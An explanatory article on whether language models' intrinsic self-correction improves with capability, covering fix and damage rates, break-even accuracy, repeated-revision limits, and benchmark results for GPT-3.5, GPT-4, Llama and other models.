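# Whether language models get better at correcting their own mistakes as they grow more capable

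## What intrinsic self-correction is and how its gain is measured

In intrinsic self-correction, a large language model revises its own answer using only the question, the answer it has already written and the abilities it acquired in training. A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. These models make mistakes, and an obvious remedy is to have the model review its answer and try again. This needs no extra software or human reader, so a developer can add it to almost any system. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether it works and whether it works better in more capable models, partly because they have measured different things under the same name.

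The term "intrinsic self-correction" comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used it to distinguish revision that draws on the model alone from revision that draws on outside information. That information can come from a search engine, a calculator, a program that runs the model's code and reports failed tests, or comments from a person or a second model. Huang and colleagues recommended dropping the word "self" in such cases. The least obvious kind of outside help is the oracle label, where the experimenter compares each answer with the true one and stops the revision as soon as they match. The model never sees the true answer, but the stopping rule prevents it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Someone who needed the model's answer could not apply this rule, because they would not have the true answer to compare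 it with.

The distinction matters because a model that can use an error message to repair its code might not have noticed the error unaided. Huang and colleagues also ask why a model that can correct itself without outside feedback did not give the right answer the first time. The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, finding values that make a long logical formula true may take an enormous search, while testing a proposed set of values is routine. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that, for the models of that time, this reply held only in tasks where checking is exceptionally easy.

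### The usual procedure

Most experiments have three steps. The model first answers the question. A second prompt asks it to review its answer and write a critique; one wording that Huang and colleagues used begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." A third prompt asks it to answer the original question again, with the critique included. Some researchers use a two-step form, which skips the written critique and asks directly for a revised answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used the two-step form for logic puzzles and word games and the three-step form for harder reasoning benchmarks. Below, "second pass" means the review and the revision together.

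Small choices in this procedure can decide the result. If the second prompt contains instructions that the first lacked, an improvement may come from those instructions rather than from the model noticing an error. Kamoi and colleagues therefore require the "best-possible" first answer as the starting point, and Huang and colleagues describe a published case in which stating the full task at the outset did better than the whole revision procedure. Choosing a prompt because it raised the benchmark score also makes the result suspect, since the choice uses information about the right answers.

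The measured gain also depends on the rule that turns the model's output into a final answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, on 1,319 school mathematics problems with a prompt that called for either KEEP or CHANGE. The model had 533 right answers before the second pass and the same 533 after it. But in 432 cases, the scoring program kept the old answer by default, without an explicit KEEP from the model. A net change of zero can therefore come from the scoring rule as easily as from a model that reviewed its answers and decided to keep them.

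### Four outcomes and an identity

Grading the answers before and after the second pass by the same standard puts every question into one of four groups: right stays right, right becomes wrong, wrong becomes right, or wrong stays wrong. Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, illustrate these groups on GSM8K, a standard set of school math word problems.

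| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong before | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The damage rate is the share of initially right answers that the second pass makes wrong, here 44 out of 230, or 19.1%. The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects, here 381 out of 1,089, or 35.0%. The net gain is the 381 corrections minus the 44 losses, divided by all 1,319 questions, or 25.5 percentage points.

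That gain may not be typical, because the model's first answers were right only 17.4% of the time. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for Llama3-8B, an earlier model of the same size. Something in the first step of Zhang's run probably lowered the model's accuracy, and part of the 25-point gain likely reflects correct answers the model would have given at first with a better prompt or a longer output limit.

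The two rates and the first accuracy fix the final accuracy completely. Write *a* for the share of questions that the model gets right at first. Of these, the fraction that survives the second pass is one minus the damage rate. Of the remaining 1 − *a*, the second pass converts a fraction equal to the fix rate. Adding the two gives

**new accuracy = *a* × (1 − damage rate) + (1 − *a*) × fix rate**

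and subtracting *a* from both sides gives

**net gain = (1 − *a*) × fix rate − *a* × damage rate.**

Yang and colleagues derived the identity in this setting, calling the fix rate the Critique Score and one minus the damage rate the Confidence Level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same formula over repeated rounds, using the accuracy after each round as the initial accuracy for the next.

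The identity holds exactly for any set of questions on which the four outcomes have been counted, and it makes no claim about how models behave. The accuracies before and after self-correction are not enough to work out how many answers a model repaired and how many it spoiled. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows this with a published GPT-4 result in which the number of right answers out of 200 fell from 191 to 183. The model could have repaired none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled seventeen, so its fix rate could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%. Many studies report only these two accuracies, which leaves open how often the models they tested repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones.

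### The break-even condition

A second pass raises accuracy only if

**fix rate × (1 − *a*) > damage rate × *a*,**

that is, only if the fix rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*). The multiplier is the number of right answers per wrong answer. Reitich points out how steeply it climbs: it is 3 when the first accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above one in nineteen means a net loss even if the second pass repairs every single error.

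Two models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K fall on opposite sides of the line. GPT-4 Turbo refers to OpenAI's April 2024 version of the model. The middle rows and the last row follow from the identity.

| | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First accuracy (*a*) | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| Fix rate | 44.9% | 23.9% |
| Damage rate | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Points gained from repairs | 13.0 | 1.5 |
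| Points lost to damage | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Accuracy after the second pass | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| Net gain | +7.1 | −1.5 |
| Damage rate at which the gain is zero | 18.3% | 1.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo spoiled right answers less than half as often as Llama3-8B did, but revision still lowered its accuracy. It had so many right answers to spoil and so few wrong ones to fix that its damage rate of 3.2% was twice the break-even rate. At Llama's first accuracy of 71%, GPT-4 Turbo's fix and damage rates would give a gain of 4.7 points, while Llama's rates at GPT-4 Turbo's first accuracy of 93.6% would give a loss of 4.9. Revision raises accuracy as long as the first accuracy, *a*, is below fix rate ÷ (fix rate + damage rate), which is 84% for Llama3-8B and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. By this measure the stronger model was the better reviser, but it lost accuracy because its first accuracy was already above its threshold.

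The swap is only arithmetic, not a forecast. The questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, so its fix rate would probably differ on a set where it failed 29% of the time. The GPT-4 Turbo figures are also based on few errors. Yang and colleagues drew three answers to each of 500 questions, and at 93.6% accuracy, each draw gives only about 32 wrong first answers for estimating the fix rate.

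Holding the fix rate constant makes it easiest to see how little damage a strong model can do before self-correction lowers its accuracy. The table compares a fix rate of 25%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's, with the impossible best case in which the second pass fixes every error.

| First accuracy | Largest possible net gain | Tolerable damage rate, fix rate 25% | Tolerable damage rate, fix rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
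| 50% | 50 points | 25% | 100% |
| 75% | 25 points | 8.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 10 points | 2.8% | 11% |
| 95% | 5 points | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 1 point | 0.25% | 1.0% |

At 99% the model may spoil one right answer in 400 before the second pass starts to cost more than it brings in.

This way of measuring gain counts a repaired answer and a spoiled one equally. Zhang gives a more general rule, with one weight for the harm of a spoiled answer and another for the extra computation, though the experiments weight repaired and spoiled answers equally and ignore computation. Counting a spoiled answer double would shrink Llama3-8B's gain from 7 points to about 1.

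The two rates also depend on the prompt. For the figures above, Yang and colleagues just asked the question again. When they instead asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider, the fix rate on GSM8K rose slightly, from 44.9% to 47.9%, but the damage rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. With the same first accuracy, the identity then gives a loss of about 2 points instead of a gain of 7. A prompt suggesting that the answer was probably correct lowered both rates and left a gain of about 5 points. Reitich therefore treats the rates as properties of the model, prompt, questions and scoring rule together. If an old model's results come from one paper and a new model's from another, the difference between them may be due to the prompts.

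### What "improves with scale" can mean

Whether self-correction improves as models grow can depend on whether it is measured by net gain in points, fix rate, damage rate, or final accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo had higher final accuracy and a lower damage rate than Llama3-8B, but Llama3-8B had a higher fix rate and a larger net gain. Either model could therefore be accurately reported as the better self-corrector, depending on the measure.

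A high fix rate alone is a poor guide to whether self-correction improves accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest fix rate of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested, 52.9%. Its accuracy also fell the most, from 85.0% to 77.4%, because it changed 18.3% of its right answers. Part of any fix rate on multiple-choice questions is luck. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gives a baseline of one third for questions with four options, which is the share of errors a model would fix on average by dropping its first answer and guessing among the others. With five options, as in CommonsenseQA, the baseline is a quarter.

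Something similar happens even in open-ended mathematics, where guessing is hopeless, because models usually generate text with some randomness. If a model answers a question correctly on half of its attempts, asking it again without any review will turn half of its wrong answers right and half of its right answers wrong. The fix rate is 50% even though the model has detected no errors, and the net gain is zero. The fix rate is therefore informative only alongside the damage rate.

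Net gain has a different weakness. It can never exceed 1 − *a*, the share of first answers that are wrong. This limit falls as first answers improve, so net gain will tend to shrink as models get stronger, even if their skill at revision stays the same. In the logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues, Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100%. Mistral's gain is ten times as large in percentage points, but it removed a little under half of its errors, while Gemini removed all of them. Stav and colleagues suggest that their strongest model may have gained less because it had little room to improve.

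The share of errors removed is one way to correct for the ceiling. Yang and colleagues proposed another, the Relative Self-correction Score. They start from an assumption: a model is at least as likely to be right on the second pass after a right first answer as it was on average the first time, and at most as likely after a wrong one. In symbols, fix rate ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − damage rate. The worst case under this assumption has a fix rate of zero and a damage rate of 1 − *a*, which gives a new accuracy of *a*². The best case has a fix rate of *a* and no damage, which gives 2*a* − *a*². The score is the position of the actual result between these two bounds:

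**score = (new accuracy − *a*²) ÷ (2*a* − 2*a*²).**

A score of 0.5 means no change. The score equals 0.5 plus the net gain divided by 2*a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the first accuracy, so a one-point gain raises the score more when *a* is close to 100%. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama3-8B scores 67.3 on GSM8K and GPT-4 Turbo scores 38.1.

This makes models of different strength easier to compare, but chance variation in a few answers changes the score most for the strongest models, which are of greatest interest here. One percentage point of accuracy moves the score by 2.4 for Llama3-8B and by more than 8 for GPT-4 Turbo. The assumption behind the bounds can also fail. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo kept only 81.7% of its right answers, less than its initial accuracy of 85.0%. And because the score depends only on the accuracies before and after correction, a model that rarely changes its answers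 can score the same as one that changes many but spoils about as many as it corrects.

"Scale", like "improves", is ambiguous. Strictly, it means the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside the network, or the amount of computation spent on training. Capability is how well the model performs, and a larger model can be less capable than a smaller one. In the GSM8K results of Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B got 91.9% of its first answers right and Llama3-70B, with ten times the parameters, got 90.7%. A model's generation is different from both its scale and its capability. GPT-4 Turbo came after GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, and successive models usually differ in their training data and methods as well. Even a real trend from one to the other may therefore be no evidence about the effect of size. Comparisons within a family, such as the small and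 large Llama3 models that Yang and colleagues also tested, come closer to isolating that effect. Even there, the larger model normally starts from a higher first accuracy, so its break-even condition is stricter.

### Equal-compute baselines

Revision costs more money and takes more time than answering once, because the three-step procedure calls the model three times for one round of revision and five times for two, compared with once for the plain answer. Kamoi and colleagues therefore separate two claims that papers often confuse. Comparing the revised answer with the first is enough to show that a model can improve its own answer, but showing that revision is worth doing requires comparing it with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

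The standard alternative to self-correction is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times from scratch, without reviewing its answers, and the most common answer is used. This works whenever a model's wrong answers vary while its right answers agree. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate procedure in which several copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, one answer per question gave 76.7% accuracy. A debate using nine responses raised that to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

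A vote over just three answers added 5.8 points in the same experiment. That experiment used a different model from Llama3-8B, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gain is close to the 7 points that Llama's second pass added. Yang and colleagues compared that second pass only with the first answer, and Stav and colleagues likewise left sampling methods for future work. Their results show that the answers got better, but not that reviewing them was the way to improve them with the least compute.

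Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, is a fairer way to match computation than counting calls, because a call that produces a one-line verdict uses far less computation than one that works the problem again from the beginning. A majority vote also needs answers that can be counted, such as a number or a letter. Ten drafts of an essay will all differ, and so will most long programs. For such tasks, Kamoi and colleagues suggest generating several candidates and ranking them. If the same model ranks them without outside help, the baseline depends on the model's ability to judge its own answers, which self-correction also needs.

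## What theory predicts about self-correction in stronger models

A stronger model makes fewer errors in its first answers, so its net gain from self-correction can shrink even if it is no worse at correcting them. The theories disagree about whether a stronger model corrects a larger share of its errors and changes a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

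The main argument that stronger models should gain more from self-correction is that checking a solution often takes less work than finding one. For the hardest problems in the class NP, for example, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If language models share this asymmetry, a model may recognise a wrong answer to a problem it cannot solve, and a better model should do so more often. Some measurements fit this prediction. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the relative advantage of checking over answering grew with training compute for some methods of checking. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that small models often turned right solutions into wrong ones during revision, while models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of repeated feedback.

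Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati reply in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) that this argument need not apply to a language model. Complexity theory counts the steps an algorithm needs, and a language model may not be running the algorithm. If it does something closer to "approximate retrieval", reproducing patterns from its training text, the number of steps in a check has little to do with how well the model performs it. Stechly and Kambhampati had made the same point with Matthew Marquez in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), where GPT-4 was no better at checking graph colourings than at producing them.

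The later paper tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the solver must colour each point in a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised. GPT-4 judged each of its own answers. If it rejected one, it tried again with all earlier attempts and criticisms in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison condition, an ordinary program judged the answers without error and told GPT-4 only whether each one was right.

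| Task | First answer | GPT-4 judges | Program judges | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

GPT-4's verdicts on colourings were right 72.4% of the time, which sounds respectable. But 382 of the 500 colourings it judged were wrong, so rejecting every one would have scored 76.4%. The two Blocksworld rows are the best evidence for the retrieval view. Checking a plan takes the same logical steps in both versions, yet GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of right plans under the familiar names and 97.1% under the disguised ones. (The Blocksworld error rates imply an overall accuracy of 82.4%, while the paper gives 71.8%, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

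These results concern one model from 2023, so they cannot show a trend. They do show that a model does not automatically benefit when checking an answer is easier than finding one. To check a colouring, a model has to go through the links one by one, and GPT-4's criticisms often cited links that did not exist. A model that could go through the links reliably would benefit. The argument that gains rise with capability therefore also depends on stronger models checking more reliably, which does not follow from complexity theory.

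### Why the first answer was not already right

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer would not have given the right one first. They argue that a well-trained model with a carefully written prompt should already give its best answer. A request to review that answer adds no information about the problem and may pull the model away from it. If that is right, stronger models have no more to gain from a second pass than weaker ones.

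However, writing an answer out can make a new check possible. Take the formula

**(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).**

A model writes from left to right, so it may choose values for A and B before working out what C must be. Suppose it makes all three true. Checking the finished answer against the formula shows that the third bracket fails, because B and C are both true. Making B false fixes that bracket and leaves the other two satisfied. Three variables have only eight possible combinations and fifty have more than a quadrillion, but checking an answer still takes only one look at each bracket.

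The logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues are problems of this type, and a second pass removed an average of 66% of the errors across five recent models. Mistral Large corrected wrong answers on 32.5% of the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on only 2.1%, whereas simply answering again would have produced about as many new errors as corrections. Models with higher initial accuracy generally fixed a larger share of their errors, as the checking argument predicts. Mistral Large, which started lowest, fixed about 50%, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 74%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which started highest, fixed 100%. This pattern is suggestive at most, because it comes from only five models from four developers.

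The pattern was different on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, where a written answer often gives the model little to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed wrong answers to right ones on 10.6% of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, close to the even split expected if it had simply answered again from scratch. DeepSeek V3.1 was less evenly balanced, at 15% and 8.5%. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how checkable the answers were in each part of a reasoning benchmark. The average gain from revision rose with that rating (rank correlation 0.65), but it also rose with how much reasoning the task required (0.54). Huang and colleagues' explanation thus seems to fit questions that depend on recall better than problems with explicit constraints.

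### Where repeated revision leads

Neither argument settles what happens when a model revises its answer many times. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derives a forecast by assuming that the fix and damage rates stay the same in every round. Let Acc_t be the accuracy after round *t*. The accuracy identity then gives

**Acc_t = Acc_(t−1) × (1 − damage) + (1 − Acc_(t−1)) × fix.**

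Collecting the terms in Acc_(t−1) and writing α for 1 − damage − fix turns this into

**Acc_t = α × Acc_(t−1) + fix.**

Accuracy stops changing at the value that this rule maps to itself. Call that value Upp. Setting both accuracies equal to Upp gives

**Upp = fix ÷ (fix + damage),**

which is also the break-even accuracy for a single revision. Subtracting Upp from both sides of the rule shows that each round multiplies the distance to Upp by α. After *t* rounds,

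**Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc_0).**

When α lies between 0 and 1, accuracy moves steadily towards Upp and never crosses it. Upp is short for "upper bound", but a model that starts above Upp falls towards it. The table applies the formula to the rates that Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K. The figures beyond the first round are forecasts.

| Model | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit (Upp) |
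|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.7% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 88.2% |

The larger Llama model has the higher limit, but revision could raise its accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 13 for the smaller one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same limit, so endless revision would erase GPT-4 Turbo's 12-point lead. That forecast is sensitive to small changes in the damage rate. If GPT-4 Turbo's rate were 1.2% instead of 3.2%, its limit would be 95%, and revision would help it.

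The formula alone doesn't predict whether gains rise or fall with scale, because it doesn't specify how the two rates change in stronger models. The prompt can also change the limit. The rates that Yang and colleagues measured under a more critical prompt put Llama3-8B's limit at 68% instead of 84%, below its starting accuracy. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, the same model's accuracy also fell towards a lower limit under an "Are you sure?" prompt.

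To test the formula, the researchers measured the rates in one round, drew the predicted curve and compared it by eye with the results of five actual rounds, averaging five sampled answers per question. They ran only some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight benchmarks, mainly two small models across the benchmarks and all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The curves matched closely. In a more demanding test, they gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct in steps of 20 percentage points, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. Llama3-8B was also the only model on which they checked that the rates stayed constant.

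The paper concludes that its theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits it found were not very high. That goes too far, since the theory allows for a model with a lower damage rate or a higher fix rate, which would have a higher limit.

### When the rates change between rounds

The assumption of constant rates is most plausible in the researchers' set-up, where the model sees only its latest answer in each round. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 saw its whole history of attempts, so its chance of repairing an answer could depend on what it had already tried.

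The overall fix rate can change between rounds even if the chance of repairing each question stays the same. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, 50 to questions where a revision succeeds 80% of the time and 50 where it succeeds 10% of the time. On average, the first round repairs 45. Of the 55 errors left, 45 belong to the harder group, so the second round repairs only 12.5, and the fix rate drops from 45% to 23%. The damage rate can fall in the same way if revision spoils the most fragile right answers first. A forecast based on one round can therefore be too high or too low.

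Reitich found errors of this sort in a two-step procedure that used a different model for each step. On pairs of linear equations, predictions based on rates pooled over all tasks differed from the final accuracy by 12 percentage points. Using separate rates for each type of task reduced the error to under 2 points.

If the rates are constant and α is positive, accuracy also cannot rise and then fall, because a model that starts below its limit must repair more answers than it spoils in every round. In open-ended answers, however, *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that early changes were often right but wrong changes dominated later as the models drifted away from the question. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested up to five passes and found almost no further information gain after the first revision. An early plateau like this does not by itself confirm the theory, because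 either a small α or a fix rate that collapses after one round could produce it.

### Self-correction as reduced uncertainty

*On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different explanation, in which an instruction such as "Please do not be biased or rely on stereotypes" activates a latent concept inside the model, here a moral orientation such as fairness. This makes the model less uncertain about its response, so its confidence matches its accuracy more closely. Performance improves until the uncertainty stops falling.

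The researchers tested this mostly on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, in tasks such as avoiding social bias and removing toxic language. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave the options in multiple-choice questions, and from how much the meaning varied across possible responses in free text. Uncertainty generally fell over successive rounds of self-correction. They detected the latent concept by comparing the network's internal activity with a direction they had trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text. Changes in this measure between two rounds predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty had risen or fallen.

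This is evidence of a link between uncertainty and performance, but Liu and colleagues did not change uncertainty directly to test whether it affects performance. They also attached the first instruction to the original question, so the model had no answer to revise in the first round. Performance on the bias task peaked in that round, so the improvement there came from a better prompt rather than self-correction. They left out reasoning tasks, which supply most of the evidence on whether self-correction improves with scale.

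If the account extends to reasoning, it predicts that a model already confident in its answer will rarely change it. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why GPT-3.5 often kept its first answers in Huang and colleagues' tests. Huang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-4 kept more of its answers because it was more confident, or because the review prompt swayed it less. If confidence grows with capability, both the fix rate and the damage rate should fall towards zero. A second pass would then do little harm, but it would leave the model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

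Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the model was too unsure to begin with, as Liu and colleagues found for theirs. If a model is right 75% of the time, becoming more confident moves its confidence closer to its accuracy when it starts at 60% confident, but further away when it starts at 95%.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Several of these accounts are consistent with a net gain near zero in a strong model, so we can't use that result to choose between them. The useful predictions are about the two rates and the kinds of question on which they change.

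| Account | Prediction for stronger models | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than solving | On easily checked tasks, the fix rate rises and the damage rate falls | Stronger models reject right answers to such tasks as often as weaker ones |
| The first answer is already the model's best | Revision repairs no more answers than it spoils | Repeated gains over a well-prompted first answer |
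| Repeated revision has constant rates | None about scale; accuracy moves steadily to one limit from any starting point | Accuracy rises over several rounds and then falls |
| Revision works by reducing uncertainty | Both rates fall as confidence grows | Models often overturn answers in which they were confident |

Counting changed answers can distinguish the second account from the fourth. If confidence explains a zero gain, the model should have changed almost nothing. If the first answer was already the model's best and the review prompt disturbed it, the model may have changed many answers, spoiling at least as many correct ones as it fixed wrong ones. Testing the checking argument requires comparing tasks as well as models, because it predicts that stronger models will be better at correcting themselves on logical formulas but not on recall questions. A lower fix rate in stronger models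 would not by itself refute the argument, since their remaining errors may be the hardest to fix.

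## Second-pass tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries

Most early tests of intrinsic self-correction used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023, along with a few models from other developers. All of these models are now obsolete, so the results are a poor guide to how well current systems revise their answers. The results are still the starting point for any trend, and the disputes they started about prompts and settings apply to later tests too.

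### Gains that depended on the right answers

In 2023, several research groups reported that models reasoned much better after reviewing their own answers. One procedure had improved results by about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues noticed that it relied on oracle labels (the known correct answers), so they reran the tests with and without the labels.

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonsenseQA. GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each, to limit the cost. Both models also answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, without any documents to consult. The temperature was 1, the default, which means the models sampled each word in proportion to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one. When the correct labels were used to stop revision once an answer was right, two rounds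 of review raised every score.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3.5, first answer | GPT-3.5, with labels | GPT-4, first answer | GPT-4, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, random guesses instead of review | 75.8 | 87.9 | 82.0 | 91.0 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 59.0 |

The third row is a baseline that uses no reasoning. When the label shows that the first answer is wrong, the experimenter eliminates that option and picks one of the other four at random. If that guess is also wrong, the next comes from the remaining three. Each guess corrects a quarter of the original errors on average, so two guesses correct half and four correct all of them. GPT-3.5's review did only slightly better than random guessing, and GPT-4's did much worse. GPT-4 corrected 7 of its 36 wrong answers, where random guessing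 would have corrected 18, even though the procedure asked it to reconsider only wrong answers.

Stechly and colleagues found something similar when they tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring and planning, which are open-ended problems with no short list of options to cross out. A program that judged GPT-4's answers served as the oracle label. The amount of detail it gave about each mistake often made no difference to the results. The researchers then removed the feedback and sent GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer. This kept most of the improvement. The gains therefore came mainly from having several attempts and a reliable judge to pick the right one, and GPT-4's use of criticism contributed little.

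### The same tests without labels

Without the labels, Huang and colleagues left each model to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
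| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

The most striking result is GPT-3.5's drop on CommonsenseQA from 75.8% to 38.1%, which means it changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. One question asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would result in, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". When told to review its answer and find problems with it, the model wrote that swords in fencing matches are usually blunted and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened often because the wrong options in CommonsenseQA tend to look relevant to the question, so a model searching for a problem can easily switch to one of them.

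The GPT-4 results are less certain because they come from only 200 questions. Reitich showed that GPT-4's first-round loss on GSM8K is consistent with anywhere from zero to nine corrected answers. If it corrected none, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If it corrected nine, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 lost five answers, too few to rule out chance. The evidence that GPT-4 got worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve.

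Huang and colleagues compared majority voting only with debate, but their figures also allow a rough comparison with a second pass. With three calls per question in both cases, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K after one round of revision and 82.5% with a majority vote over three separate answers. The vote used the March 2023 release and the revision used the June one. The researchers chose the June release for revision because the March release almost always labelled its first answer correct. With the March release, their main finding might have been that review changes nothing.

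Huang and colleagues also re-examined a reported success that did not involve labels. In an earlier experiment, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised the share of words it used from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt did not make clear that the model had to use every word, while the review prompt had it identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

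### More models and milder prompts

An obvious objection was that asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. The third prompt made this worse by telling the model to improve its answer "based on the problems you found", whether or not it had found any. In a revised version of the paper from March 2024, Huang and colleagues kept the original figures and added GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. They ran both at temperature 0 with three review prompts that did not suggest whether the answer was right or wrong. The table gives accuracy after one round on 200 questions per benchmark.

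| Review prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Answer may be right or wrong; report serious problems | 88.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Decide whether it is right; if wrong, find the problems | 90.0 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 26.0 |
| Verify the answer and explain | 91.0 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 24.0 |

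Accuracy fell in all twelve cases, but by very different amounts. After the request to verify and explain, GPT-4 Turbo got one fewer question right on GSM8K. Of the prompts tried on Llama-2-70B, the same request lowered accuracy the least on GSM8K, by 4 points, and the most on CommonsenseQA, by 40. So no prompt did the least harm in every case, and a ranking of prompts from one benchmark may not hold on another.

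### Why a hint of error costs accuracy

When Yang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B "Are you sure?", it lost accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) as well as on GSM8K. That question is the critique prompt in the table below, which also shows the neutral and confidence prompts from the same experiment. The net gains are calculated from the two rates and the model's first accuracy, which was 71.0% on GSM8K, 62.2% on MMLU and 62.3% on BoolQ.

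| Benchmark | Prompt | Fix rate | Damage rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | +4.9 |
| | Neutral | 44.9% | 8.3% | +7.1 |
| | Critique | 47.9% | 22.3% | −1.9 |
| MMLU | Confidence | 2.0% | 1.0% | +0.1 |
| | Neutral | 13.1% | 5.1% | +1.8 |
| | Critique | 36.0% | 28.9% | −4.4 |
| BoolQ | Confidence | 8.9% | 3.9% | +0.9 |
| | Neutral | 29.8% | 14.0% | +2.5 |
| | Critique | 62.3% | 45.4% | −4.8 |

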